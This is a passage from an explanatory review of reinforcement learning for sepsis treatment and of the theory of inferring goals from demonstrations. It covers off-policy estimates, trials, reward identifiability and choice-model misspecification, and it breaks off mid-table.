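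At the most favourable end of the 95 percent confidence intervals, giving less fluid would reduce mortality by 4.7 percentage points in CLASSIC and 4.4 in CLOVERS. The estimate for the AI Clinician implied that it would prevent half the deaths, which would be a reduction of about 21 points in CLASSIC and 7 in CLOVERS. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the benefit must come from fitting doses to individual patients rather than from the general shift toward less fluid and more vasopressor.

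The trials neither confirm nor refute the AI Clinician's policy, because they gave each group one strategy and didn't test doses fitted to each patient. Suppose half of all patients have a 10 percent risk of death on low fluid and 20 percent on high fluid, and the other half have the reverse. Either strategy would lead to 15 percent mortality, so a trial would find no difference, but a policy that always chose correctly would lower mortality to 10 percent. To halve mortality in this example, the wrong choice would have to triple every patient's risk, from 7.5 to 22.5 percent, which seems unlikely.

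There is some evidence of smaller gains from matching fluid treatment to the patient. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease* reanalyzed 196 CLOVERS patients and found 21.7 percent mortality on low fluid and 39.4 percent on high fluid. Subtracting these patients from the trial's totals leaves 12.9 percent on low fluid and 11.1 percent on high fluid for everyone else. Even if we take these figures at face value, giving low fluid to patients with advanced kidney disease and high fluid to everyone else would have led to overall mortality of about 12.4 percent, compared with 14.0 percent if everyone got low fluid. The researchers chose this group after the trial, and the difference among the other patients could easily be chance. Still, it's reasonable to think, as the review *Fluids in sepsis* does, that some groups benefit from less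 fluid and others from more.

### A more modest estimate from the same database

The strongest argument for learning from records is that trials can compare only a few strategies, while doctors' varied decisions contain information about many more. Estimates from records can also be modest. Shahn, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Fluid-limiting treatment strategies among sepsis patients in the ICU*, used records of 1,639 patients from the Boston database used to develop the AI Clinician. They published their results while the CLOVERS trial was still running, partly to help interpret it.

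They estimated what would happen if doctors treated patients as usual but stopped giving fluid once the total reached a fixed limit. As in importance sampling, they gave more weight to patients who stayed under the limit even though similar patients often exceeded it. They also moved measurements to the next hour if a nurse took them after a change in the fluid rate, so that those measurements couldn't help explain the change.

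A limit of 8 litres had the largest estimated benefit, a 1.0-point reduction in 30-day mortality (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 1.6). The log has plenty of data on this policy, because 1,480 of the 1,639 patients stayed under 8 litres. For a limit of 4 litres, the estimate was a 0.1-point increase, with an interval from a 2.0-point reduction to a 2.3-point increase.

The 4-litre limit is closest to what CLOVERS tested, since its low-fluid patients received a median of 3.3 litres in total and the others 5.4. Both analyses found little or no effect on mortality, which is mildly encouraging for the method, but the CLOVERS result is also consistent with a 3-point benefit. The 8-litre estimate is even harder to check, because a trial would need about 43,000 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 17 to 16 percent. Records may be the only evidence available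 about effects this small, but hidden confounding could easily produce an apparent effect of the same size.

### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a much narrower decision than the AI Clinician's. Each hour, their policy decides only whether to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine.

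They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and evaluated it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In the outside hospitals, doctors gave vasopressin to 31 percent of patients, while the policy would have given it to 87 percent. The policy would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

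The policy's estimated advantage under weighted importance sampling was 31 reward points (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 52). A second analysis adjusted for recorded differences between patients and compared them by whether their treatment matched the policy's advice in each hour. The odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower when it matched (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91).

This evidence is stronger in several ways than the AI Clinician's. A start-or-wait decision gives doctors fewer ways to disagree with the policy. From the published counts, roughly 850 of the outside patients (8 percent) seem to have been treated as the policy recommended throughout, compared with 0.6 percent for Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis policy. Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested simple rules. Giving everyone vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock showed no benefit (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94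 to 1.30), so the analysis doesn't automatically favor starting early. However, in about 500 of the roughly 850 matching cases, neither the doctors nor the policy started vasopressin. Many of those patients were probably less ill, which is the same problem that made zero-drug policies look good.

### What the critics found

The reward is one of the main things critics object to. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website that appraises critical-care studies, lists the reward's values as 1 point for each hour survived, 1 to 3 points for improvements in measurements such as lactate, and −20 for death. Without the points for improvements, a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours gets 24 points, the same as a patient who dies in intensive care after 44 hours. A patient who dies after 60 hours gets 40.

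This makes the 31-point advantage hard to interpret. About 41 percent of the outside patients died, so preventing every death would avoid penalties averaging only about 8 points per patient. The rest would have to come from extra hours and better measurements, unless the study reports the advantage on a different scale. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, also warn that small repeated rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death, and they recommend a test with a reward in which death always outweighs the other terms.

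When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every part of the reward equal weight, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. Equal weights make death count for even less, so this isn't strong evidence against the original policy. But the benefit also lost significance with two-hour time steps, and with a discount factor of 0.95 the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). A large benefit from better timing should probably be less sensitive to these choices.

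Hidden confounding could also explain the result. The study's reported E-value is only 1.46, and the same calculation for the weaker end of the confidence interval gives about 1.27. The records left out the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled it, and Murray and colleagues say antibiotics were missing too. One of these could plausibly have that much influence.

The Bottom Line also raises a problem with support, since the learning algorithm could choose actions that doctors had never taken in a similar state without being penalized. Murray and colleagues question the simple rules used for comparison, such as starting vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7. Guidelines already suggest starting it at around 0.25 to 0.5, so the rules were easy to beat. Murray and colleagues propose 0.25 as a fairer comparison.

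Existing trials give some reason to doubt a large effect. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and similar drugs. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that VANISH, one of the earlier trials, started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.16, even lower than the OVISS policy's median. But these trials didn't test a rule that chose the time for each patient, so they can't settle the matter either.

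### A trial of earlier vasopressin

The VASSPR trial tests the general direction of the OVISS advice. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between two recommendations in a random order. One is to add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other is to add it when that dose reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

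ClinicalTrialsFind's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* shows that the trial's scheduled completion date was July 31, 2026, and that its results are due within a year of that date. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support giving vasopressin earlier, but it would also suggest that hospitals could get much of the benefit by using one fixed threshold. If the thresholds do equally well, the OVISS policy might still help by choosing the right time for each patient.

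Kalimouttou and colleagues say that the policy needs trials before doctors use it. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team plans to introduce it in real clinical settings. New sepsis policies still depend on old records. In November 2026, Lee reported that a policy exceeded the doctors' value by 0.214 on a doubly robust estimate and that fitted Q-evaluation gave a consistent result. The effective sample size was 1.9, so this agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

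### Moving a policy to another setting

An estimate from one setting may not apply in another. In CLOVERS, 92 percent of patients were in an emergency department at enrolment, and about 15 percent died. In CLASSIC, all were in intensive care, and 42 percent died. The AI Clinician was trained only on records of intensive-care patients, many of whom had already received hours of treatment elsewhere.

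The AI Clinician's four-hour steps are too long for emergency care. In ARISE FLUIDS, the median time to starting vasopressors was 0.4 hours in one group and 1.4 hours in the other. Both times fall within the AI Clinician's first step, so the policy cannot distinguish between starting now and starting in an hour. OVISS uses one-hour steps, which could just about separate the two.

Records also vary between hospitals. In the OVISS data, 57 percent of patients at the Pittsburgh hospitals were on a ventilator at the onset of shock, compared with 1 percent at the Boston hospital. The Boston figure is hard to believe for intensive-care patients on norepinephrine, which suggests that the databases record ventilation differently. Ventilation is one of the policy's inputs, so the policy may give similar patients different advice because of how their hospitals keep records.

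Despite these differences, treatment that matched the policy was associated with lower mortality in all the outside databases. This makes it less likely that the result came from a quirk of the California data, but it does little to rule out confounding. If doctors everywhere consider the same unrecorded signs, the same bias will appear in every database.

### Tests in other conditions

Prospective tests are easier in diabetes, because blood glucose responds to insulin within hours and patients can measure it themselves. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite a study by Jafar and colleagues that tested an insulin-dosing program in simulation and in people. They also cite REINFORCE, a trial of personalized messages to help people take their medication. A messaging program can learn by trying messages on patients, so its success wouldn't show that policies learned from old records work.

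Insulin dosing in intensive care is closer to the sepsis problem. In a doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, Luo (2025) trained insulin policies on hospital records and estimated that they performed comparably to clinicians. Luo used naive baselines to choose the evaluation method, which guards against some of the failures seen in sepsis, but the result is still an estimate from records.

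Prospective studies can measure quite different things:

- **Acceptance:** whether doctors follow the advice. They may follow bad advice or ignore good advice, so this says little about whether the policy is right.
- **Intermediate measures:** whether the advice changes doses, blood glucose or blood pressure.
- **Patient outcomes:** whether patients live longer, recover better or have fewer complications.

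Success on one measure doesn't imply success on another. *Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation* found that doctors chose more consistent hormone doses for fertility treatment when they had AI assistance. The paper includes an explicit warning against concluding that patients did better. More consistent doses would be an improvement only if the earlier variation was mostly error, and some of it may have reflected real differences between patients.

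### A trial that would test the estimate

To test an off-policy estimate, researchers would have to fix the policy, publish its predicted result, and then randomly assign similar patients to the policy or to usual care. They would have to measure the same outcome as in the prediction, over the same period, and compare the size of the benefit with the predicted size. If the predicted fall in mortality was 8 percentage points and the trial found a fall of 2, the policy would be useful but the estimate would be badly wrong.

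A trial needs fairly few patients to test a claim of a large effect. If mortality were 16.4 percent under usual care, as in the AI Clinician's second database, and the policy halved it, a trial of about 660 patients would have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. All three fluid trials were larger than that.

Doctors would need to follow most of the recommendations, with exceptions for safety. If they followed the advice for only half the patients, a true benefit of 8 points might appear as 4. That result would be relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy the program, but it wouldn't fairly test an estimate that assumed full adherence. In CLOVERS, adherence was 96 to 97 percent in audited cases, though its protocol was much simpler than one that sets a new pair of doses every four hours.

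A third group, treated by a simple fixed rule, would show whether individual advice adds anything. In the vasopressin case, the rule could be to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.25. Without this group, researchers could not tell whether the policy beat usual care just because it gave more patients vasopressin early.

Researchers could also test off-policy evaluation on finished trials. They could use only the standard-care patients in CLASSIC to predict mortality under restricted fluid, then compare the prediction with actual mortality in the restricted-fluid group. Doctors' choices within standard care would be confounded, as they are in ordinary records, but researchers would know the right answer. The test would work only if enough standard-care patients happened to receive little fluid, and a single success could be luck. Repeating it across many trials would show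 how often, and by how much, estimates from records are wrong.

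## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about goals

Theorists studying how much doctors' choices could reveal about their goals usually start with an easy case, in which the learner has unlimited records with nothing missing. Even these records generally wouldn't be enough to identify a single goal.

### The condition for optimal behavior

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which rewards would make an observed policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the patient's state, and write $\pi(s)$ for the action that doctors take in state $s$. As Oh shows in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and every action $a$,

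$$\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

The doctors' action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action would lead to.

A constant reward always meets this condition. If every state earns 1 point and decisions go on forever, every state is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the two sides are equal whatever the doctors do. Any record is therefore consistent with doctors who don't care what happens to their patients. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, according to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That excludes the constant reward, but it is only a convention. The doctors' real goals may not produce a wide margin, because the best dose and the second-best may be almost equally good.

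### Choices with errors

People don't always take the best action, and most later work allows for mistakes. The *softmax* choice model, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better actions more often and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the person takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the better action. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and when it is very large the person makes almost no mistakes.

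Suppose a high dose is worth 60 and a low dose 50. With $\beta=0.1$, doctors give the high dose $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73 percent, of the time. A learner can infer from the 73 percent that $\beta$ times the difference in value is 1. If it also knows $\beta$, it can infer that the difference is 10 points, but it can't infer the values themselves, because values of 10 and 0 would produce the same choices.

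A constant reward would predict an even split, so these choices rule it out. Mistakes can therefore help the learner. If doctors always gave the high dose, the learner could infer only that they rated it higher, but their occasional low doses let it infer by how much. This inference, however, depends entirely on the assumption about mistakes. If doctors gave the low dose 27 percent of the time because the pharmacy kept running out of the high dose, the inferred 10-point difference would not measure how much more they valued the high dose.

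### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards produce the same softmax behavior in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Two kinds of change to a reward leave this behavior the same, so a learner can't detect them from demonstrations. The first is potential shaping, which designers use to give earlier feedback and which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward. The second moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average for each state and action the same.

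Together, these changes can turn one goal into a very different one. Suppose a patient has low blood pressure, which a vasopressor will restore and waiting won't. Of patients with restored pressure, 90 percent survive, compared with 60 percent of those whose pressure stays low. Ignoring the discount, consider two rewards:

| Event | Survival reward | Pressure reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure restored | 0 | 90 |
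| Pressure stays low | 0 | 60 |
| Patient survives | 100 | 0 |
| Patient dies | 0 | 0 |

The vasopressor is worth 90 and waiting is worth 60 under both rewards, so softmax doctors would make the same choices. The first reward can be converted into the second in two steps. Setting $\Phi$ to 90 for restored pressure and 60 for pressure that stays low means that, after restored pressure, survival earns 10 and death earns −90. These average to zero at 90 percent survival, so replacing both with zero does not change behavior. The same works for patients whose pressure stays low.

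*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit, using a variant of softmax in which people expect to make mistakes later too. Leaving out the time index and setting $\beta$ to 1, it is

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+\nu(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')].$$

Only the first term of the formula comes from the data, so the learner can assign any value $\nu(s)$ to each state and still get a reward that explains the behavior perfectly.

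Even more rewards fit if doctors never make mistakes, because their choices then reveal which action is best but not by how much. They also reveal very little about states that perfect doctors avoid. The reward there can be almost anything, as long as it never makes going there attractive. (Policy evaluation has a similar problem with treatments that doctors never gave.)

### When the ambiguity matters

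The ambiguity left by softmax behavior is harmless if a system will use the learned reward in the setting where people produced the data, because all the rewards that fit the data rank every policy in the same order there. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a program can do nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward.

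The ambiguity can matter once actions have different consequences. Suppose the system moves to a hospital whose patients have weak hearts. The vasopressor still restores their pressure, but only 50 percent of those who get it survive, while 60 percent survive without it. The drug is now worth 50 and waiting is worth 60 under the survival reward, but the drug is still worth 90 under the pressure reward. Two systems that behaved identically in the first hospital would make opposite choices here, and no number of records from that hospital could have shown which system had the right goal.

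Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an action's effects differ in the new setting, a reward function that perfectly fits the old behavior can give that action any expected reward there. The result requires that rewards be allowed to depend on the next state, as both rewards in the table do.

To get a single answer, researchers often add a *normalization*, a condition that only one of the fitting rewards meets. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains how such a condition selects one reward to represent all those that fit. If researchers assume in the blood-pressure example that doing nothing earns zero in every state, the only reward that fits is 30 points for giving the vasopressor and zero for anything else, including survival. This reward perfectly predicts the choices of the first hospital's doctors,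 but a system that maximized it would give the drug to patients with weak hearts too.

Data from several settings are more useful than data from one. If the same doctors also worked in the second hospital and mostly withheld the drug there, the pressure reward would no longer fit their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer to new settings if the observed ones differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, even if the data don't identify the reward completely. In practice, this also requires people to have the same goal in every setting and to understand how the settings differ.

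Results from 2025 and 2026 mostly extend the theory without removing the ambiguity about rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for very general state and action spaces, that behavior determines a reward only up to shaping and changes to the rewards for events that never happen under the observed policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model itself, so a better estimator can't remove it.

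*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims to find a reward that leads to nearly the same strategic responses as another player's true reward, rather than to recover that reward exactly. Even this weaker goal can be impossible if the learner sees only one fixed pair of strategies. According to the paper, error bounds for exact recovery also get worse as the rarest action becomes less likely. Under a softmax choice model, if $\beta$ times the difference in value between two actions is 10, people take the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. A learner would need a very large log to measure that difference, even if the choice model were exactly right.

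### Separating goals from planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without knowing how people turn goals into actions. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, the whole process, biases included, that turns what the person wants into what they do, so the person's policy is $\pi=p(R)$. They assume that the learner already knows $\pi$ completely and can predict what the person would do in any situation. The learner must then split $\pi$ into $p$ and $R$.

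The first step of the argument is that any reward $R$ fits the person's policy $\pi$, because there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$. Observing more settings helped with the two hospitals, but it doesn't necessarily help here, because the person may plan badly in all of them.

Such a planner seems absurd, and an obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. The second step shows that this doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$, so any pair that fits already contains the whole policy and can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs need hardly anything more. Applied to a hospital, they would describe:

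- doctors who have no goals and give fixed doses out of habit
- doctors whose only goal in each state is to give exactly the dose they give
- doctors who want to avoid exactly those doses and always do the opposite of what they want

The third step is that a sensible explanation takes a longer program. Suppose doctors want patients to survive but overestimate the benefit of fluids. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this bias is in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for goods. A full explanation would also have to include that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also need judgments about what counts as a bias, which vary between cultures and even with the order of survey questions. A learner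 that prefers short programs would therefore favor the absurd explanations.

This third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann state it only as a conjecture. Another of their results doesn't depend on it. Reversing both parts of any sensible pair gives a person who wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible for it. The two reversals cancel out, so the behavior is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish doctors who want their patients to live from doctors who want them to die but consistently choose the worst way to achieve that.

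The length of a program depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but that would assume the answer. Counting a program's running time doesn't solve the problem either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex also fails, because an absurd explanation can use one trick in some states and a different one in the rest.

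The ambiguity also affects what counts as manipulation. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, their purchases fit both the explanation that they really like it and the explanation that the advertisement overrode what they wanted.

### Adding assumptions or other evidence

People judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational that they didn't learn from observing behavior. Even a crude assumption can rule out some explanations. If we assume that people usually choose the better option when the choice is easy, we can reject the explanation that doctors want their patients to die. We still couldn't tell whether a doctor who gives little fluid wants to protect the lungs or wrongly believes that fluid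 won't help, since both explanations are plausible.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision could also help identify their goal. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If we could see whether her reasoning uses the cards or Bob's behavior, we could tell which goal she has. However, that requires knowing what the parts of her reasoning refer to, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

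Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann, who discuss an earlier version, write that the method assumes that people plan in a way close to softmax and that the learner can train its model of the planner on examples where the reward is known. For instance, instructors could tell doctors to maximize survival in a training simulator, and a learner could learn how their decisions fall short. It could then look for the same errors on the ward, provided that doctors also make them there. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report that Shah and colleagues found it difficult to learn biases without prior knowledge.

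### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Most researchers choose a model that they hope is roughly right. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested what happens when it isn't by comparing learners that knew a simulated person's bias with learners that always assumed softmax. Wrongly assuming softmax did far more harm than the biases themselves. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and went to a nearby reward without noticing one farther away. A learner that assumed softmax would conclude that the distant reward couldn't be much larger, while one that knew about the short-sightedness would draw no conclusion about that reward.

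Hong and colleagues show that when actions are continuous, a choice model can in the worst case be almost exactly right in every state and still produce a reward that is badly wrong. Their proof uses hypothetical people who differ from the model only at the exact actions in the record. For example, doctors might set infusion rates to many decimal places, and only those with one unusual goal might be strongly drawn to the exact numbers recorded. This preference hardly affects their overall behavior, but it makes the record strong evidence for the unusual goal. A learner unaware of the preference will miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider such a coincidence unlikely.

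Their second theorem excludes cases like this. It assumes *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that people who already prefer chocolate to vanilla never switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that describe the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ the learner's estimate, and $D$ the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's actual choices and the model, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Then

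$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $c$ is larger the more strongly the assumption holds. A better choice model therefore guarantees a lower limit on the error. But the limit can be too loose to be useful. For people who undervalue the future, Hong and colleagues show that $D$ is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

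where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $\gamma^*$ and $\tilde\gamma$ the true and assumed discount factors. With 25 actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, this is 2,500. For comparison, the divergence between always choosing one of 25 actions and choosing among them at random is only 3.2.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In one, 10 people played a spacecraft-landing game, and the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, then shifted the learner's model of how players choose actions step by step from a near-perfect player toward this imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation. The error also shrank smoothly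 in tests with simulated biases, such as short-sightedness and underestimating the role of chance.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved which errors each choice model can tolerate. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behavior has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the same result. The softmax model is much safer. Even if people don't follow it, the learner will find a reward with the same best actions as the true one, provided people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often. A wrong value of $\beta$ doesn't change the best actions either, because it only rescales the reward. In the two-dose example, assuming $\beta=1$ instead of 0.1 would shrink the difference from 10 points to 1, but the high dose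 would still be better.

Wrong assumptions about the discount factor, or about what people expect their actions to do, are more serious. Skalse and Abate proved that, in the worst case, nearly correct assumptions about these don't give a nearly correct reward (2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). In 2022, they had presumed that nearly correct assumptions would be enough.

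Suppose people use a discount factor of 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98. The inferred reward could include a penalty of 1,000 points for entering some state and a bonus of 1,020.4 points one step later. At 0.98 these cancel out, so including them doesn't change the learner's predictions. At 0.99 they amount to a gain of 10.2 points, and a system that used the correct discount factor would seek out that state. Multiplying both the penalty and the bonus by 1,000 would raise the gain to about 10,200 points. A large enough penalty and bonus can therefore make the reward badly wrong, however small the error in the discount factor.

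A doctor's false beliefs can also lead a learner to infer the wrong goals. Suppose a doctor gives a vasopressor to patients with weak hearts, believing it will save 90 percent of them, when it actually saves 50 percent and waiting would save 60 percent. A learner that assumes the doctor knows the true figures may infer that the doctor prefers patients to die, or values blood pressure for its own sake.

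Small errors about behavior itself can also reverse the inferred goal. Doctors who slightly favor the high dose might give it 50.1 percent of the time, and doctors who slightly favor the low dose 49.9 percent. Their behavior is almost identical, but their goals rank the doses in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a measure under which mistaking one goal for the other is the largest possible error, and they criticize Hong and colleagues for using one under which two such rewards are close. Both measures are useful. The mistake would matter little to these doctors in their own hospital, because they hardly care which dose they give, but it could matter more in a setting where the difference between the doses is larger.

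The optimistic experiments and the pessimistic theorems are compatible because they let the learner consider different ranges of rewards. In the landing game, only the pad's position was unknown, so the learner could not infer a reward with huge penalties and offsetting bonuses. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the possible rewards might remove some of their worst cases, as long as the true reward remains among them. This condition is easy to meet for the landing game, but much harder when the reward must include everything a doctor or patient cares about.

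### Telling mistakes from preferences

Courts and hospitals often record outcomes as well as decisions. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, uses both to study when records can show that decision-makers make systematic mistakes, rather than have unusual preferences or know something the record omits. The main example is a judge who decides which defendants to release before trial, based on their risk of failing to appear in court. The record shows whether released defendants appeared, but not whether detained defendants would have.

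The test needs an *exclusion condition*, the assumption that some recorded characteristics affect the judge's estimate of risk but not how much the judge minds each kind of error. For example, researchers may allow for judges who are harsher toward one race, but assume that earlier missed court dates matter only as a sign of risk. The test also needs an upper limit on how many detained defendants would have failed to appear if released.

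A judge who uses the available information correctly will release defendants whose risk is below some threshold and detain those above it. The threshold may differ by race, and the judge may have noticed things in court that nobody recorded. Even so, among defendants of the same race, no released group can have a higher failure rate than the maximum possible rate in any detained group. Let $x_0$ be the characteristics that may affect preferences and $x_1$ those that affect only beliefs. Let $\mu_1$ be the failure rate among released defendants and $\bar\mu_0$ the upper limit for detained ones. The judge's decisions are consistent with accurate beliefs exactly when, for every $x_0$,

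$$\max_{x_1}\mu_1(x_0,x_1)\le\min_{x_1}\bar\mu_0(x_0,x_1).$$

(The maximum covers groups from which the judge released someone, and the minimum covers groups from which the judge detained someone.)

Random assignment of judges can provide the upper limit. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 percent of defendants with no previously missed court dates, and 5 percent of those released fail to appear. A lenient judge with similar defendants releases 95 percent, and 10 percent of those fail to appear. Even if everyone the lenient judge detained would have failed to appear, the failure rate for the whole group is at most 14.5 percent. The strict judge's released defendants account for 3 of those 14.5 points, so the 40 percent that judge detained account for at most 11.5. The failure rate among those detained defendants would therefore be at most about 29 percent.

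Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race who have missed two court dates, and 40 percent of them fail to appear. This judge has released people who were riskier than some of those detained, and private information can't explain that.

Without the exclusion condition, the judge might be less bothered by a failure to appear when the defendant has missed court before. Without an upper limit on the missing outcomes, the judge might have known that every detained defendant would flee. In either case, the judge's decisions could be free of mistakes.

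In the 2022 working paper, Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013. Their decisions responded too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. Using an algorithm only for the decisions where these mistakes occurred raised a worst-case estimate of social welfare by up to 20 percent and never lowered it. Replacing the judges entirely lowered the estimate by up to 25 percent under some weightings of missed court dates against detentions. Even when judges make systematic mistakes, their other decisions may contain useful information that the algorithm lacks.

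If a judge passes the test, the records also reveal something about the judge's preferences. Suppose 20 percent of the riskiest released group fail to appear, and the lowest upper limit on that rate for any detained group is 30 percent. The judge's threshold must lie between the two, so the judge considers releasing someone who fails to appear between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as detaining someone who would have appeared. This range assumes that these are the only two errors the judge cares about.

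The exclusion condition is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Rambachan notes that researchers may base it on laws or social norms about what *ought* to matter. A judge who wants to punish people for missing court would then fail the test because of a preference, not a wrong prediction. A failed test shows that the judge has inaccurate beliefs or preferences outside the assumed range, but not which of the two. Rambachan suggests reporting how the results change under different exclusion conditions.

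For sepsis, researchers might assume that lactate affects doctors' beliefs about which dose will work but not how much they value a patient's survival. This exclusion condition seems plausible. The missing outcomes are a bigger obstacle, because a dose affects whether the patient lives, whereas detaining a defendant doesn't change whether that person would have appeared in court if released. Rambachan extends the theory to treatments in an appendix, but researchers would still need credible limits on how patients would have done on doses they didn't receive.

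## How the clinical failures carry over to inferring goals

Much of the theory of inferring goals assumes complete records. Hospital records have gaps, and the gaps that misled researchers about which treatments work can also mislead a system about what doctors were trying to achieve. The argument has four premises:

1. Logs omit some of what people knew, wanted and were able to do.
2. To infer goals from a log, a learner needs a choice model, and it can apply that model only to the recorded states.
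3. Where reasons are missing from the log, or people make errors that the choice model leaves out, a wrong goal can fit the log as well as the right one.
4. Testing the inferred goal on further data from the same log doesn't expose the mistake, because those data have the same gaps.

If these claims are true, nobody should let a system optimize a goal inferred only from logs in ways that depart from the logged behavior, unless there is independent evidence that the goal is right.

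The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans made parts of this argument in 2017. They warned that a learner with a wrong model of a person can predict the person's actions well and still be wrong about their values. The model may be wrong about which actions the person could take, what information they had, or what long-term plan they were following. For example, suppose someone who wants a drink walks to a cafe that has already closed. A learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk.

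### Patients who don't want treatment

Suppose a log contains many severely ill patients whose records are identical. Of these patients, 71 percent want life-prolonging treatment and 29 percent have told their doctors they don't. The doctors nearly always follow the patient's wishes, but nobody enters those wishes in the log.

| | Share of patients | Treated | Preference for treating |
|---|---|---|---|
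| Want treatment | 71% | 98% | 3.9 |
| Don't want treatment | 29% | 2% | −3.9 |
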